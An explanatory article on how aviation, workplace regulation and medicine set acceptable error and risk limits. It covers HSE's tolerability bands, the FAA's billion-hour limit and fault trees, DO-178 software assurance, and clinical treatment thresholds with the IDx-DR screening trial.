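# Acceptable error rates in safety-critical fields, and why surprising machine behaviour is a hazard

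## What counts as an error, and why "intolerable" does not mean zero

An acceptable error rate is the limit a field sets on how often its systems or workers may make mistakes. Aviation, medicine and cybersecurity all set such limits because mistakes can kill, injure or do costly damage, and nobody has found a way to eliminate them. A system that is right 99.9% of the time gives one wrong answer in a thousand. Someone who consults it once a day will get a wrong answer about once every two years and nine months, while an organisation that runs it a million times a day will get about a thousand wrong answers daily. How much harm those errors do depends on how people use the answers.

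### Errors, failures, hazards and risks

An error rate is the number of errors divided by the number of opportunities to make one. Here "error" has its everyday meaning of a wrong output or action, but engineers often use the word more narrowly. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) distinguishes between a fault, an error and a failure. The fault is the cause, the error is the wrong internal state it produces, and the failure is the event in which the service users receive departs from what is correct. Many errors never lead to a failure. Suppose a programmer mistypes a conversion factor in the software of a drug pump. The mistyped factor is the fault, and the wrong dose that the software then holds in memory is the error. The failure occurs when the pump delivers that dose, unless a separate check rejects the number first.

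Aviation defines errors differently. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the US Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) guidance for aircraft makers, defines an error as an omission or wrong action by crew or mechanics, or a mistake in requirements, design or implementation. A failure is an occurrence that stops a part from working as intended, so an error can cause a failure but is not a failure itself. The FAA applies its limits to a third category, the failure condition, which is a state of the aircraft that is caused by one or more failures or errors and affects the aircraft or the people aboard.

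A hazard is a state of a system that can lead to harm in some circumstances. Britain's workplace regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), gives the example of water on a staircase in *ALARP "at a glance"*, a guide for its staff (ALARP means "as low as reasonably practicable"). Severity is how bad the harm would be, and risk combines that severity with the likelihood of the harm. A wet staircase is the same hazard in an empty building as in a crowded station, but the risk is much greater in the station. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) argue in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* that hazards lie in a system's surroundings, so nobody can judge a mechanism safe on its own. This is why the FAA certifies aeroplanes, engines and propellers but not software by itself. A hazard can also exist without any failure, as when a car's camera works exactly as designed but cannot see through fog.

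None of these quantities means anything without a unit. The FAA states probabilities per flight hour, usually calculated by dividing the chance of a failure condition during a typical flight by the length of that flight. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a failure can happen only at landing and happens once in a million flights. The rate is one per ten million flight hours on an aircraft that makes ten-hour flights and one per million on an aircraft that makes one-hour flights, although a passenger runs the same risk per flight on both. For an emergency shutdown system that sits idle for years, the useful figure is failures per demand, meaning per occasion when the system is needed. A diagnostic test has an error rate per patient. A program that monitors a computer network has one per event, and there can be so many events that even a tiny rate produces a very large number of false alarms.

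Careful writers mix units too. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a report by a committee of the US National Academies, compares a 5% error rate on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, with failure rates below one in a billion for critical subsystems. The committee judges the gap nearly impossible to close by statistical learning alone. But the 5% is per image, while limits of one in a billion are normally per hour of operation. A camera that takes 30 images a second takes 108,000 in an hour, and at a 5% error rate it would misread 5,400 of them, which makes the gap look far wider. However, a vehicle that tracks an object across many images may be unaffected by misreading one, which makes the gap look narrower. The committee may well be right, but we can't tell from these two numbers without knowing how many misread images in a row it takes to cause harm.

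### Random failures, systematic faults and surprises

Bearings wear out, wires corrode and memory chips stop working. Nobody can tell when a given part will fail, but across a large fleet such random failures occur at a fairly steady rate, which engineers can measure and plan around. A spare greatly reduces the risk of losing a function. If each of two pumps has a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing on a given day, and nothing links the two failures, the chance that both fail that day is one in a million.

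A systematic fault, by contrast, is a mistake in requirements, design, code or training that causes failure whenever its trigger occurs. Avižienis and colleagues call a fault dormant until it produces an error and active once it does. For example, software that mishandles 29 February always contains the fault but fails on only one day in four years, and on that day every copy fails at once, including the spares. Replacing the unit with a new one of the same kind doesn't help. Such software fails as often as its trigger occurs, so its failure rate can jump when the surroundings change, even if nobody has modified the system.

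Testing finds these faults reliably only in simple systems. The FAA notes that engineers used to catch development errors through exhaustive tests and direct inspection, but they may be unable even to list all the possible states of a complex system. For such systems, the agency therefore accepts development assurance, which is evidence of how rigorously people specified, built and checked the system, instead of a measured failure rate.

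A specification can be wrong. Avižienis and colleagues count it as a failure when a system does exactly what its specification requires but the specification described the job badly. Such errors may be the main remaining danger in modern aircraft. Bloomfield and Rushby report that no accident of a modern aircraft has come from a failure to check the implementation against its safety requirements, and that investigators have traced all of them to the requirements. They can only mean accidents in which the aircraft's own systems were at fault, since crews and weather still bring aircraft down. Their example is MCAS, a function on the Boeing 737 MAX that pushed the nose down based on the reading of a single sensor. It led to fatal crashes because nobody had dealt with the hazard of that sensor failing.

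Surprising behaviour, which is distinct from error, is behaviour that the designers, assessors or operators did not predict and so did not prepare for. Many errors are predicted. For example, a laboratory that knows its test gives a false alarm in two cases out of a hundred can order a second test for every positive result. Surprising behaviour may also be harmless or even an improvement, as when route-planning software sends a driver down a road that no local would have chosen and the driver arrives sooner. An unforeseen failure can do more harm than a foreseen one of the same frequency because nobody has prepared for it.

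### Tolerable risk

People in safety-critical fields call accidents intolerable, and they mean it. The director general of the International Air Transport Association (IATA), the airlines' trade body, said in IATA (2026), "The goal for aviation remains zero accidents and zero fatalities." Regulators still set limits above zero, partly because zero is unattainable. HSE tells its staff that the risk from an activity never disappears entirely unless the activity stops. Nor could anyone demonstrate a rate of exactly zero, because the next use might fail however many earlier ones were safe.

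The other reason is that removing a risk has drawbacks, which can include new risks. HSE gives two examples in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), its public account of how it decides what is safe enough. A ban on one solvent may push firms towards a more dangerous one, and a fan that clears fumes from a workshop may blow them over the neighbours. HSE adds that electricity gives each person a yearly risk of death of around one in a million, but also lights homes and runs life-support machines. Bill Callaghan, who chaired the commission above HSE, said at the document's launch that risks "cannot, and should not, be eliminated", according to EHS Today's *Agency Defines 'Unacceptable', 'Tolerable' and 'Negligible' Risks*.

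A tolerable risk is one that a society or regulator accepts in return for a benefit, provided somebody keeps it under control. The term entered British regulation through Sir Frank Layfield's planning inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station. In 1986 he recommended that HSE publish guidelines on tolerable levels of risk from nuclear plants, and argued that public opinion should underlie the evaluation. HSE later extended the idea to all workplace hazards and sorted risks into three bands.

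| Band | Yearly risk of death to one person | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Above 1 in 1,000 for workers; above 1 in 10,000 for members of the public who have the risk imposed on them | HSE rules the activity out whatever its benefits, unless the operator can cut the risk or there are exceptional reasons to keep it |
| Tolerable | Between those limits and 1 in a million | The operator may carry on for the sake of the benefits, but must assess the risk, review it and keep it as low as reasonably practicable |
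| Broadly acceptable | Below 1 in a million | HSE usually asks for nothing more, unless a reasonably practicable improvement is available |

HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH* (COMAH is the set of British rules on major accident hazards) says that the operator of a major chemical site whose risk is in the top band must reduce it "almost irrespective of cost".

HSE calls these numbers guidelines that came out of deliberation and negotiation, and admits that the upper limits "rarely bite". In 1999/2000 the yearly risk of death was about 1 in 13,000 in farming and forestry and 1 in 21,000 in construction, far below the limit for workers. Public concern can also lead HSE to act when the average risk is low. In the late 1990s gas killed about one person in 1.5 million each year, which was within the broadly acceptable band, but HSE still pursued landlords who skipped safety checks because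 the danger fell on tenants who had little control over it.

HSE has a separate limit for accidents that kill 50 or more people. It regards such an accident as intolerable if its estimated frequency at a single major industrial site exceeds 1 in 5,000 a year. This limit cannot be compared directly with the 1 in 10,000 for members of the public, because it applies to accidents per site rather than deaths per person. If 5,000 people lived near a site and an accident with a frequency of 1 in 5,000 a year killed 50 of them at random (again an illustration), each resident's risk would be 1 in 500,000 a year. HSE based the criterion on the precedent of Canvey Island, on the Thames, where ministers judged the industrial installations just tolerable after improvements.

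Most decisions concern risks in the middle band, which must be made as low as reasonably practicable. The test comes from a 1949 Court of Appeal judgment, Edwards v. National Coal Board. The owner of a hazard must weigh the risk against the sacrifice needed to avert it, in money, time or trouble, and may refuse the measure only if the sacrifice is grossly disproportionate. This is stricter than weighing costs against benefits, because the presumption favours the safety measure. Suppose a new valve would prevent, on average, half a death over the life of a plant. In 2001 HSE valued preventing one death at £1 million, which makes the benefit £500,000. If the valve costs £800,000, it would fail an ordinary cost-benefit test, but HSE could still require it. There is no formula for gross disproportion, and HSE offers only extreme examples. Spending £1 million to spare five workers bruised knees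 is plainly grossly disproportionate, while spending £1 million to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people plainly is not. In most cases inspectors skip the arithmetic and compare what a firm does with recognised good practice.

The framework is still in force. In June 2025 HSE was moving it to web pages and did not intend to change its principles. It was also reviewing the guidelines that inspectors use to apply the rule.

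### Worse outcomes must be rarer

Limits on deaths cover only the worst outcomes, and most errors end in something milder, so regulators grade failures by severity and allow the milder ones to happen more often. The FAA expects that a minor failure condition, such as one that slightly increases the crew's work, may happen once or more in the life of every aircraft. A major one, which may injure someone, should not happen to every aircraft, though it may happen several times across a number of them. A hazardous one, which may kill a few people, may happen a few times in the combined life of all aircraft of one type. A catastrophic one, which causes multiple deaths and usually the loss of the aircraft, should never happen in that combined life. The agency translates this into a limit of about one in a billion flight hours.

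An accident that kills one person every hundred years and one that kills a hundred people every ten thousand years both cause an average of 0.01 deaths a year. An outcome a hundred times worse must therefore be a hundred times rarer to keep the expected harm the same. Public reaction may require it to be rarer still, since HSE observes that a single railway disaster can make a risk unacceptable even if it looked low for every passenger. One overall error rate is therefore a poor safety target. If a hospital knows only that its software is 99.9% accurate, it cannot tell whether the remaining 0.1% consists of misspelt names or wrong doses.

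### How far aviation has got

Commercial flying shows how low a non-zero limit can go. The National Academies give its fatality risk in 2022 as 0.11 per million sectors (a sector is one flight, from take-off to landing). At that rate, a person who took one flight a day would fly for about 25,000 years, on average, before a fatal accident. The National Academies attribute the figure to jets, but in their source, IATA (2023), it covers the whole industry. IATA counts the share of people aboard who die, regardless of the size of the aircraft, so a crash that kills half of them counts half as much as one that kills everyone.

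When fatal accidents are this rare, a single year's figure is a poor measure of safety. IATA's *2025 Full Year Accident Update* (2026) gives a fatality risk per million sectors of 0.22 in 2021, 0.03 in 2023, 0.06 in 2024 and 0.17 in 2025. At the 2023 rate, someone who flew every day would go about 90,000 years on average before a fatal accident; at the 2025 rate, about 16,000. Flying did not become several times more dangerous in those two years, since just two of the eight fatal accidents in 2025, out of 38.7 million flights, caused more than three quarters of the deaths on board. Longer averages are steadier. IATA puts the rate at one fatal accident per 5.6 million flights for 2021–2025, compared with one per 3.5 million for 2012–2016. But these averages hide large regional differences, since the five-year fatality risk was 0.01 per million sectors for airlines registered in Europe and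 1.83 for those registered in Africa.

At the global five-year average of 0.12 per million, a passenger who takes ten flights a year has an annual risk of roughly 1.2 in a million, close to the line where HSE considers risk broadly acceptable. A pilot who makes 500 flights a year has a risk of about 1 in 17,000, well inside HSE's limit for workers. Both figures are illustrations that take the worldwide average as the risk of every flight. They are of little direct use to an aircraft designer because they are based on deaths per flight from any cause, such as a tired crew, an icy runway or a broken part. The designer of an autopilot needs to know how often that one system may fail in an hour of flight.

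## How aviation arrives at one catastrophic failure in a billion hours

The limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours goes back to Concorde, the supersonic airliner that Britain and France developed in the 1960s. According to an appendix to the FAA's guidance, British regulators estimated that severe accidents happened about once in a million flight hours and, roughly, that aircraft systems caused a tenth of them. They concluded that systems should cause a severe accident on Concorde less than once in ten million hours.

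That limit covered all the systems together, so checking it meant analysing every hazard and adding up the results, which the regulators found impractical. They assumed instead that an aircraft has at most a hundred catastrophic failure conditions, and gave each an equal share of the total:

10⁻⁶ × 1/10 × 1/100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour

The FAA adopted this scheme in 1982 and still uses the same values.

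Other accounts reach the same figure from different starting points. The aviation magazine *Vertical* starts from the 1970s rate of about four accidents per million hours, a tenth of them due to systems. It explains that regulators wanted new aircraft to be safer than old ones, so they tightened the rate for systems from four per ten million hours to one. *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* (Rushby, 2011) derives the figure without accident data. A hundred aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year for 33 years accumulate about ten million hours. If each aircraft has ten systems, each with ten catastrophic failure conditions, and no such failure should be expected in the life of the fleet, each condition may occur no more than about once in a billion hours. All three accounts assume a hundred conditions and round to a power of ten, so the figure is better seen as a sensible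 convention than as a measurement.

The limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours was originally intended to give a failure condition at most a 1 in 100 chance of occurring in ten million flight hours, according to *Normalized Average Probability*, an article on the mathematics website MathPages. Fleets now fly more hours than that. A hypothetical modern fleet of 5,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 25 years, would fly 375 million hours in all. Over that time, a failure condition exactly at the limit would have a nearly one in three chance of occurring at least once, and a hundred such conditions would cause about 37 catastrophes. Real fleets do far better, presumably because most catastrophic failure conditions are much rarer than the limit allows.

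### From severity to a limit

The binding rule in the FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024) requires a catastrophic failure condition to be "extremely improbable". The figure of one failure in a billion hours comes from the guidance, not the law, and a manufacturer may propose another way to comply.

Engineers start by listing the aircraft's functions, such as stopping on the runway. For each function, they ask what would happen if it were lost or went wrong, and they sort the resulting failure conditions by severity. The FAA limits how often failures in each class may occur.

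| Class | Aircraft | Passengers | Pilots | Limit per flight hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins | Physical discomfort | Slightly more work | 10⁻³ (1 in 1,000) |
| Major | Significantly smaller safety margins | Physical distress, possibly injuries | Discomfort or significantly more work | 10⁻⁵ (1 in 100,000) |
| Hazardous | Much smaller safety margins | Serious or fatal injuries to a small number | Too distressed or overloaded to do their job reliably | 10⁻⁷ (1 in 10 million) |
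| Catastrophic | Usually destroyed | Two or more deaths | Death or incapacitation | 10⁻⁹ (1 in a billion) |

These limits are order-of-magnitude figures. Component failure rates are seldom precise, so the FAA may accept a calculated probability up to three times the limit for a hazardous or catastrophic condition. It requires no calculation for minor conditions.

Some failures are dangerous only in one phase of flight, such as landing. On long flights, averaging the probability of such a failure over the whole flight would make the system look safer than it is. The FAA's current guidance therefore has engineers divide the probability per flight by one hour for these failures, however long the flight is.

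### A small fault tree

To check a design against its limit, engineers often draw a fault tree. They put the failure condition at the top and work down to the failures that could cause it. They multiply the probabilities of two independent failures if both must occur, and add them if either would be enough. MathPages' *Changes in Appendix F of AC 25.1309-1B* notes that adding is accurate enough for rare events.

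Suppose pilots can raise or lower an aircraft's nose only through two computers. Either one is enough, but losing both is catastrophic. Each fails once in 100,000 hours, both work at take-off, and an average flight lasts five hours.

- The chance that a given computer fails during a flight is 5 × 10⁻⁵.
- The chance that both fail is 5 × 10⁻⁵ × 5 × 10⁻⁵ = 2.5 × 10⁻⁹ per flight.
- Dividing by five hours gives 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ per flight hour, which is half the limit.

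Each computer fails ten thousand times too often to be used alone, but the two together meet the requirement. Engineers reach such low failure rates by combining ordinary parts in this way. MathPages calculates how often each component could fail for the same overall risk on a ten-hour flight. A single component could fail no more than once in ten billion hours. With two components, each could fail once in about 316,000 hours, and with four, once in about 1,800 hours.

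The multiplication is valid only if nothing links the failures. Suppose now that both computers draw their power from one unit, which fails once in ten million hours. Its failure is enough to cause the catastrophe, so the engineers add it to the tree:

5 × 10⁻¹⁰ + 10⁻⁷ ≈ 10⁻⁷ per flight hour

The same two computers now exceed the permitted failure rate by a factor of a hundred, and more reliable computers would make almost no difference. The FAA therefore expects manufacturers to look for links between failures that a fault tree can leave out. Engineers check each zone of the aircraft for equipment that could damage its neighbours. They also study outside events, such as a bird strike or a burst tyre, and mistakes in design or maintenance that could affect several units at once.

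### Why meeting the number is not enough

A power unit that failed only once in a trillion hours would bring the total back under the limit, but the FAA would still reject the design because no single failure may cause a catastrophe, however improbable. The agency treats any set of failures as a single failure unless the manufacturer can show that they are independent. Designers must assume that any one part may fail on any flight. The FAA wrote in its 1988 guidance that a record without a given failure mode "can never be enough" to rule it out.

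The ban has narrow exceptions. A manufacturer may disregard a failure that any knowledgeable, experienced person would dismiss as unrealistic, but may not use a probability calculation to make that case. Some dangers, such as fragments from a burst engine rotor, fall under separate rules. The ban generally makes sense because engineers can measure a failure rate of one in 100,000 hours across a fleet, while a rate of one in a trillion for a single part would be little more than an assertion.

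Backups can also fail without anyone noticing, which leaves the aircraft one failure away from disaster. The FAA calls a failure latent if nothing reveals it when it occurs. It tightened its rules in 2024 partly because poorly controlled latent failures had contributed to accidents and incidents. Manufacturers must now eliminate significant latent failures where practical, and otherwise keep the time they stay hidden to a minimum, unless the aircraft would meet its limits even with the failure present. Stricter conditions apply where two failures together would be catastrophic and either could stay hidden for more than one flight. The manufacturer must show that:

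- adding further protection is impractical;
- once the hidden failure has occurred, the remaining risk of catastrophe is no more than about 1 in 100,000 per flight hour;
- the chance that the hidden failure is present does not exceed 1 in 1,000.

An example in the FAA's guidance shows how a design can meet the billion-hour limit and still break the 1-in-1,000 rule. One part fails once in ten million hours. A second part fails four times in a million hours, can do so unnoticed, and is checked every 1,000 hours, so the chance that it has already failed can reach 4 in 1,000, which breaks the rule. On a flight of two and a half hours, the chance of both failures is one in a billion, or 0.4 in a billion per flight hour, which is within the billion-hour limit. If the second part were checked every 250 hours, the design would meet both limits.

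The extra rule exists because an average can hide a few very dangerous flights. If one aircraft in a thousand has a failed backup, the average risk across the fleet may still be very low, even though the people on that aircraft depend on a single part. The FAA first proposed a 1-in-1,000 limit for nearly all significant latent failures. Garmin, which makes aircraft electronics, objected that the limit would apply even where disaster required four or five failures, and the agency moved the general limit from the rule into its guidance.

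The FAA states that its limits are not accident-rate goals or expectations, and that a calculated probability of one in a billion does not suffice if experience indicates that the failure can happen. The calculations also leave out most human error. The agency considers it infeasible to estimate the probability of pilots' mistakes, so analysts may assume that a crew will respond correctly if the warning is recognisable and the workload is not excessive. If that assumption is wrong, the true risk may be far higher than the calculated one. Vertical argues that nobody systematically checks such assumptions throughout an aircraft's service life, and that manufacturers should keep updating their assessments with operational data.

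### Why software gets no failure rate

A fault tree needs a probability for every item at the bottom. Engineers can estimate one for a pump from the record of similar pumps. Software fails because of systematic faults rather than wear, and the FAA explained in 1988 that it was not feasible to assess the number or kinds of errors left in a program after development and testing. It is also infeasible to test software for long enough to demonstrate a failure rate of one in a billion hours.

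Engineers can often judge how much harm a software failure would do. The FAA gives the example of a system that warns pilots of windshear, a sudden change in the wind. Its software may be complex, but it can fail only by giving false alerts, misleading information or no warning. How rigorously a manufacturer must develop software therefore depends on the worst failure condition the software could cause.

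The usual standard for this development assurance is DO-178, from the American standards body RTCA. The 1992 edition, DO-178B, lists 66 objectives, such as producing plans, reviewing the requirements and testing the code. The current edition, DO-178C, builds on it and adds supplements on newer programming and checking methods. Both editions have five levels of assurance.

| Level | Worst failure condition the software could cause | Limit for that condition, per flight hour | Objectives in DO-178B | What tests must exercise in the code |
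|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 10⁻⁹ | 66 | Each condition's separate effect on a decision |
| B | Hazardous | 10⁻⁷ | 65 | Both outcomes of every decision |
| C | Major | 10⁻⁵ | 57 | Every statement |
| D | Minor | 10⁻³ | 28 | No set share |
| E | No safety effect | None | None | No set share |

The limits in the table apply to the failure condition as a whole. DO-178 does not turn them into failure rates for software, though people often read them that way. For example, *DO-178C Enhances Safety-Critical Avionics Software Development*, an article in the trade magazine Electronic Design, wrongly gives one failure in a billion hours as the maximum for Level A software.

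At the higher levels, developers must meet more objectives, and people independent of the development team must do more of the checking. Developers must also trace each requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it. If they find code that doesn't trace to any requirement, they must account for it, since it might do something nobody intended.

Structural coverage measures how much of the code the tests have exercised. For example, a program might be meant to raise the spoilers, panels on the wing that destroy lift after landing, only if the wheels are on the ground and the pilot has armed the system. But the programmer writes "or" instead of "and".

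A test with both conditions true runs every statement, which is enough for Level C, and the spoilers rise as they should. Level B also requires a test in which the decision comes out false. If the tester makes both conditions false, the spoilers correctly stay down and the test misses the mistake. Level A requires modified condition/decision coverage, which means testers must show that each condition can change the outcome by itself. They therefore have to test an armed system with the wheels off the ground, and they find the mistake when the spoilers rise in flight.

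Rushby points out that the criterion not only makes testing thorough but also forces the requirements to be about as detailed as the code, because testers must derive the tests from the requirements yet achieve full coverage of the code. Measuring coverage also exposes code that no test can reach.

### Process rigour and the service record

Rushby asks why more evidence that software is correct should make failures rarer by any particular factor. The limits concern how often something fails, while the objectives in DO-178 concern whether the software is correct. Between Levels B and A, the limit for the failure condition becomes a hundred times stricter, but the standard adds only one objective and more independent checking. Nobody has published a calculation that connects the objectives to the limits.

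There is also little data. Daniels (2014), in *The Efficacy of DO-178B*, found no public evidence of the defect rate Level A achieves, or of any difference between the levels. Daniels cites an analysis by Andy German, who checked the software of the C-130J, a military transport aircraft, for anomalies without running it and found no significant difference between Levels A and B. That result is suggestive at most, because many anomalies in code never cause a failure, and a count of them is a poor measure of how serious they are.

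The best reply is the service record. Rushby wrote in 2011 that nobody had attributed a crash in passenger service to a software error, and Daniels repeated the point three years later, when more than 22,000 certified jets were in service. Software had also prevented many accidents, and Rushby credits terrain-warning systems with largely eliminating a kind of crash that once caused half of all aviation deaths. Both accounts predate the two 737 MAX crashes. The fault in MCAS, the software involved, lay in its requirements rather than its code, but the crashes still count against any broader claim that certified software has never helped to bring down an airliner.

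They also fit an older pattern, since Rushby and Daniels had both traced most software incidents to unsafe requirements, not programming mistakes. DO-178 therefore seems to work well for its main purpose, making code match its requirements. The record is much weaker evidence that the requirements are right.

Even for the code, a record with no failures does not establish a failure rate of one in a billion hours. If we assume for illustration that the 38.7 million flights of 2025 averaged two and a half hours, the world's airliners would together need about ten years to fly a billion hours, and no single version of a program runs on all of them.

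To connect correctness with failure rates, Rushby uses the idea of "possible perfection". Software is perfect, in this sense, if it will never cause a safety failure however long it runs. Then:

chance of failure ≤ chance that the software is imperfect × chance that it fails if imperfect

Regulators of nuclear protection systems assume the software is imperfect, and rely on tests to show that it fails less than once in every thousand times it is called on. Aviation regulators in effect assume that imperfect software will fail, so all their assurance has to come from a low chance that the software is imperfect. If Level A software really failed less than once in a billion hours, DO-178B would have to reduce that chance to about one in a billion.

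Rushby doubts that aviation software fails as rarely as once in a billion hours. Software had played a part in one accident with serious injuries and in several lesser incidents, on programs that had run for far less than a billion hours, so recent software might fail once in ten million hours or more often. Testing the complete aircraft might ensure that even imperfect software fails with a probability below one in a thousand. Dividing one in ten million by one in a thousand gives a chance of about one in 10,000 that the software is imperfect. Rushby admits that the calculation takes shortcuts, and it mixes failures per hour with failures per demand, so it gives only a rough idea of the gap.

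Software could fail once in ten million hours without causing any crashes, because it rarely works alone. Daniels describes a Boeing 777 that pitched violently after a unit supplying speed and position data failed. The pilot disengaged the autopilot and landed normally. Daniels suspects that the industry may have relied on automation less than it supposed. If so, the service record is evidence about software, backups and pilots together, and would be weaker evidence about aircraft whose crews could not step in.

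Conditions outside the standard also contribute to the record. Rushby lists a small number of experienced manufacturers, designs that change slowly, and thorough investigation of accidents and incidents, and worries that outsourcing is eroding some of these advantages. Daniels worries that as long as nobody knows which objectives prevent accidents, a company that drops some to save money could drop one that matters. To find out, Daniels proposed an experiment in which one team would check an existing open-source program to Level D, while another would check the same program to Level C and then do the extra work for Levels B and A. Counting the defects found and the effort spent at each step would show what each level adds.

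## How medicine trades missed cases against false alarms

Medicine has no equivalent of aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours, because doctors have no safe option like grounding an aircraft. A patient with chest pain may already be in danger before a doctor does anything. Sending the patient home may be fatal, but admitting everyone with chest pain would expose many healthy people to drugs, scans and procedures they don't need. Doctors therefore weigh the risk of acting against the risk of not acting, and the balance differs from one illness to the next.

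A test's sensitivity is the share of sick people it detects, and its specificity is the share of healthy people it clears. A better test can improve both, but with any given test, a doctor who acts on weaker evidence will miss fewer sick people and treat more healthy ones.

### The treatment threshold

Pauker and Kassirer (1975), in *Therapeutic Decision Making*, worked out how sure a doctor should be before treating. Let p be the probability that the patient has the disease. B is the benefit of treating a sick person, compared with leaving that person untreated, and C is the cost of treating a healthy one. Both must be in the same unit, such as years of life. Treatment gains B with probability p and loses C with probability 1 − p, so it is worthwhile when

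pB > (1 − p)C

Moving the terms that contain p to one side gives p(B + C) > C, and therefore

p > C / (B + C)

The threshold depends only on the ratio of B to C. If a miss is 19 times as harmful as a false alarm, then B = 19, C = 1 and the threshold is 1/20, or 5%. Among 100 patients who each have a 5% chance of being ill, treatment would help five sick people by 19 units each and harm 95 healthy people by one unit each, so the gains and losses are equal. At a 4% chance, the gain would be 76 units and the loss 96, so the doctor should not treat. A doctor who follows this rule deliberately accepts both kinds of error, treating up to 19 healthy people for each sick one and leaving some sick people untreated.

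The ratio also determines how to use a test. In the example below, 50 of 1,000 patients are ill, and a doctor can choose among three cut-offs for a blood test. The last two columns give the total harm from errors, measured in false alarms.

| Cut-off | Missed cases | False alarms | All errors | Cost if a miss counts 19 | Cost if a miss counts 99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1 | 380 | 381 | 399 | 479 |
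| Middle | 5 | 95 | 100 | 190 | 590 |
| High | 15 | 19 | 34 | 304 | 1,504 |

If a miss is 19 times as harmful as a false alarm, the middle cut-off is best. If it is 99 times as harmful, the low cut-off is best, because missing only one case outweighs its 380 false alarms. The high cut-off is not the best choice at either ratio, although it makes the fewest errors and is right 96.6% of the time.

Doctors can often order another test before deciding whether to treat. In *The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making* (1980), Pauker and Kassirer accounted for this option by setting two thresholds for the probability of disease. Below the lower threshold, the doctor should neither test nor treat, because the harm from the test's risks and false alarms would outweigh the benefit of finding the rare case. Above the upper one, the doctor should treat without testing. Between the two, the test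 is worthwhile.

B and C are hard to measure. Patients disagree about how bad a side effect is compared with a small chance of dying. Doctors also have their own reasons to fear a miss, since a patient is more likely to sue over an overlooked heart attack than over an unnecessary scan.

### How many heart attacks may an emergency department miss?

Emergency doctors have openly debated how much risk is acceptable when they send home a patient with chest pain. In *Missed Diagnoses of Acute Cardiac Ischemia in the Emergency Department*, Pope and colleagues (2000) followed 10,689 patients who came to ten American hospitals with chest pain or similar symptoms. The hospitals sent home 19 of the 889 who were having a heart attack, or 2.1%. Than and colleagues (2013) later surveyed more than a thousand emergency clinicians for *What is an acceptable risk of major adverse cardiac event in chest pain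 patients soon after discharge from the Emergency Department?* Most wanted the risk to be 1% or lower. The American College of Emergency Physicians was slightly more lenient in its 2018 policy on suspected acute coronary syndromes (heart attacks and the unstable angina that can precede them), assuming that most patients and clinicians would accept a 1% to 2% rate of major cardiac events within 30 days.

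These percentages have different denominators. Pope and colleagues divided the missed heart attacks by all heart attacks. The survey and the policy use the share of discharged patients who then have a serious cardiac event, which can include death or an urgent procedure as well as a heart attack. The 19 missed patients were 2.1% of those with heart attacks but 0.18% of everyone who came in. If the hospitals had sent half of all the patients home (an invented figure), the missed heart attacks would have been about 0.36% of those discharged. A department could therefore meet a 1% limit on cardiac events among discharged patients while missing far more than 1% of heart attacks.

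The threshold formula can also be used in reverse, to infer how a doctor weighs the two errors. A doctor who admits every patient with at least a 1% risk is treating a miss as 99 times as bad as an unnecessary admission. A 2% threshold implies a ratio of 49, and a 0.1% threshold a ratio of 999. But a threshold applies to each patient's risk, while the published limits are averages over everyone discharged. Since most people sent home are well below the threshold, a department can use a 2% threshold and still have an average risk under 1% among those it discharges.

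A stricter limit isn't necessarily safer. In 2005, Kline and colleagues used Pauker and Kassirer's method to estimate that further testing for an acute coronary syndrome would do more harm than good if the patient's probability of having one was below about 2%. This threshold depends on how dangerous the tests are, so it should fall as they become safer.

### Goals fixed before a trial

A company that sells a diagnostic device cannot leave the balance between missed cases and false alarms to each doctor's judgement. For a new kind of device, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) may agree on performance goals with the manufacturer before the trial starts, so that nobody can choose a standard that favours the device after seeing the results.

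IDx-DR was the first system that the FDA authorised to make a diagnosis without a doctor interpreting the image. It examines photographs of the retina for damage caused by diabetes, which can lead to blindness if untreated. The system either refers the patient to an eye specialist or recommends another screening in 12 months. Abràmoff and colleagues (2018) described the decisive trial in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system for detection of diabetic retinopathy in primary care offices*. The goals were a sensitivity above 85% and a specificity above 82.5%. The trial enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites, where staff without experience in eye photography took the pictures. The researchers compared the system's results with an independent centre's grading of more detailed images of the same eyes.

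The analysis covered 819 people. By the FDA's count, 198 had more than mild disease and the system found 173 of them, a sensitivity of 87.4%. It correctly cleared 556 of the other 621, a specificity of 89.5%. The published paper gives 87.2% and 90.7%. Both results exceeded the goals, but the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity was about 82%, so the true sensitivity could still be below 85%.

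The FDA authorised the system in April 2018 even though it had missed one case in eight. That rate would be far too high for an aircraft's flight controls, but a missed patient is due for screening again a year later, the disease usually progresses slowly, and many people with diabetes skip the yearly eye examination. Of the 581 people the system cleared, 25 (4.3%) had the disease. Of the 238 it flagged, 65 (27%) did not have it and would have visited a specialist unnecessarily. The same error rates would be unacceptable in a system that decides which patients with chest pain may go home.

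Other autonomous systems have followed, especially for the same disease. The FDA cleared EyeArt in 2020, AEYE-DS in 2022, and a version of AEYE-DS for a handheld camera in 2024. Each clearance covers a stated use and a particular version, and separate rules govern later changes.

### Manufacturers set their own limits

Most medical devices do not have to meet a numerical goal like the one for IDx-DR. Manufacturers generally follow ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices, whose current edition dates from 2019. It requires manufacturers to set their own criteria for acceptable risk but does not specify a level. The manufacturer lists the hazards, estimates the probability and severity of the harm each could cause, and compares the results with its criteria. If a risk is too high, the manufacturer must first try to eliminate or reduce it through the design,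 then add protective measures such as alarms, and only then rely on warnings and training. If a risk still exceeds the criteria and cannot practicably be reduced further, the manufacturer may accept it only by showing that the medical benefits outweigh it.

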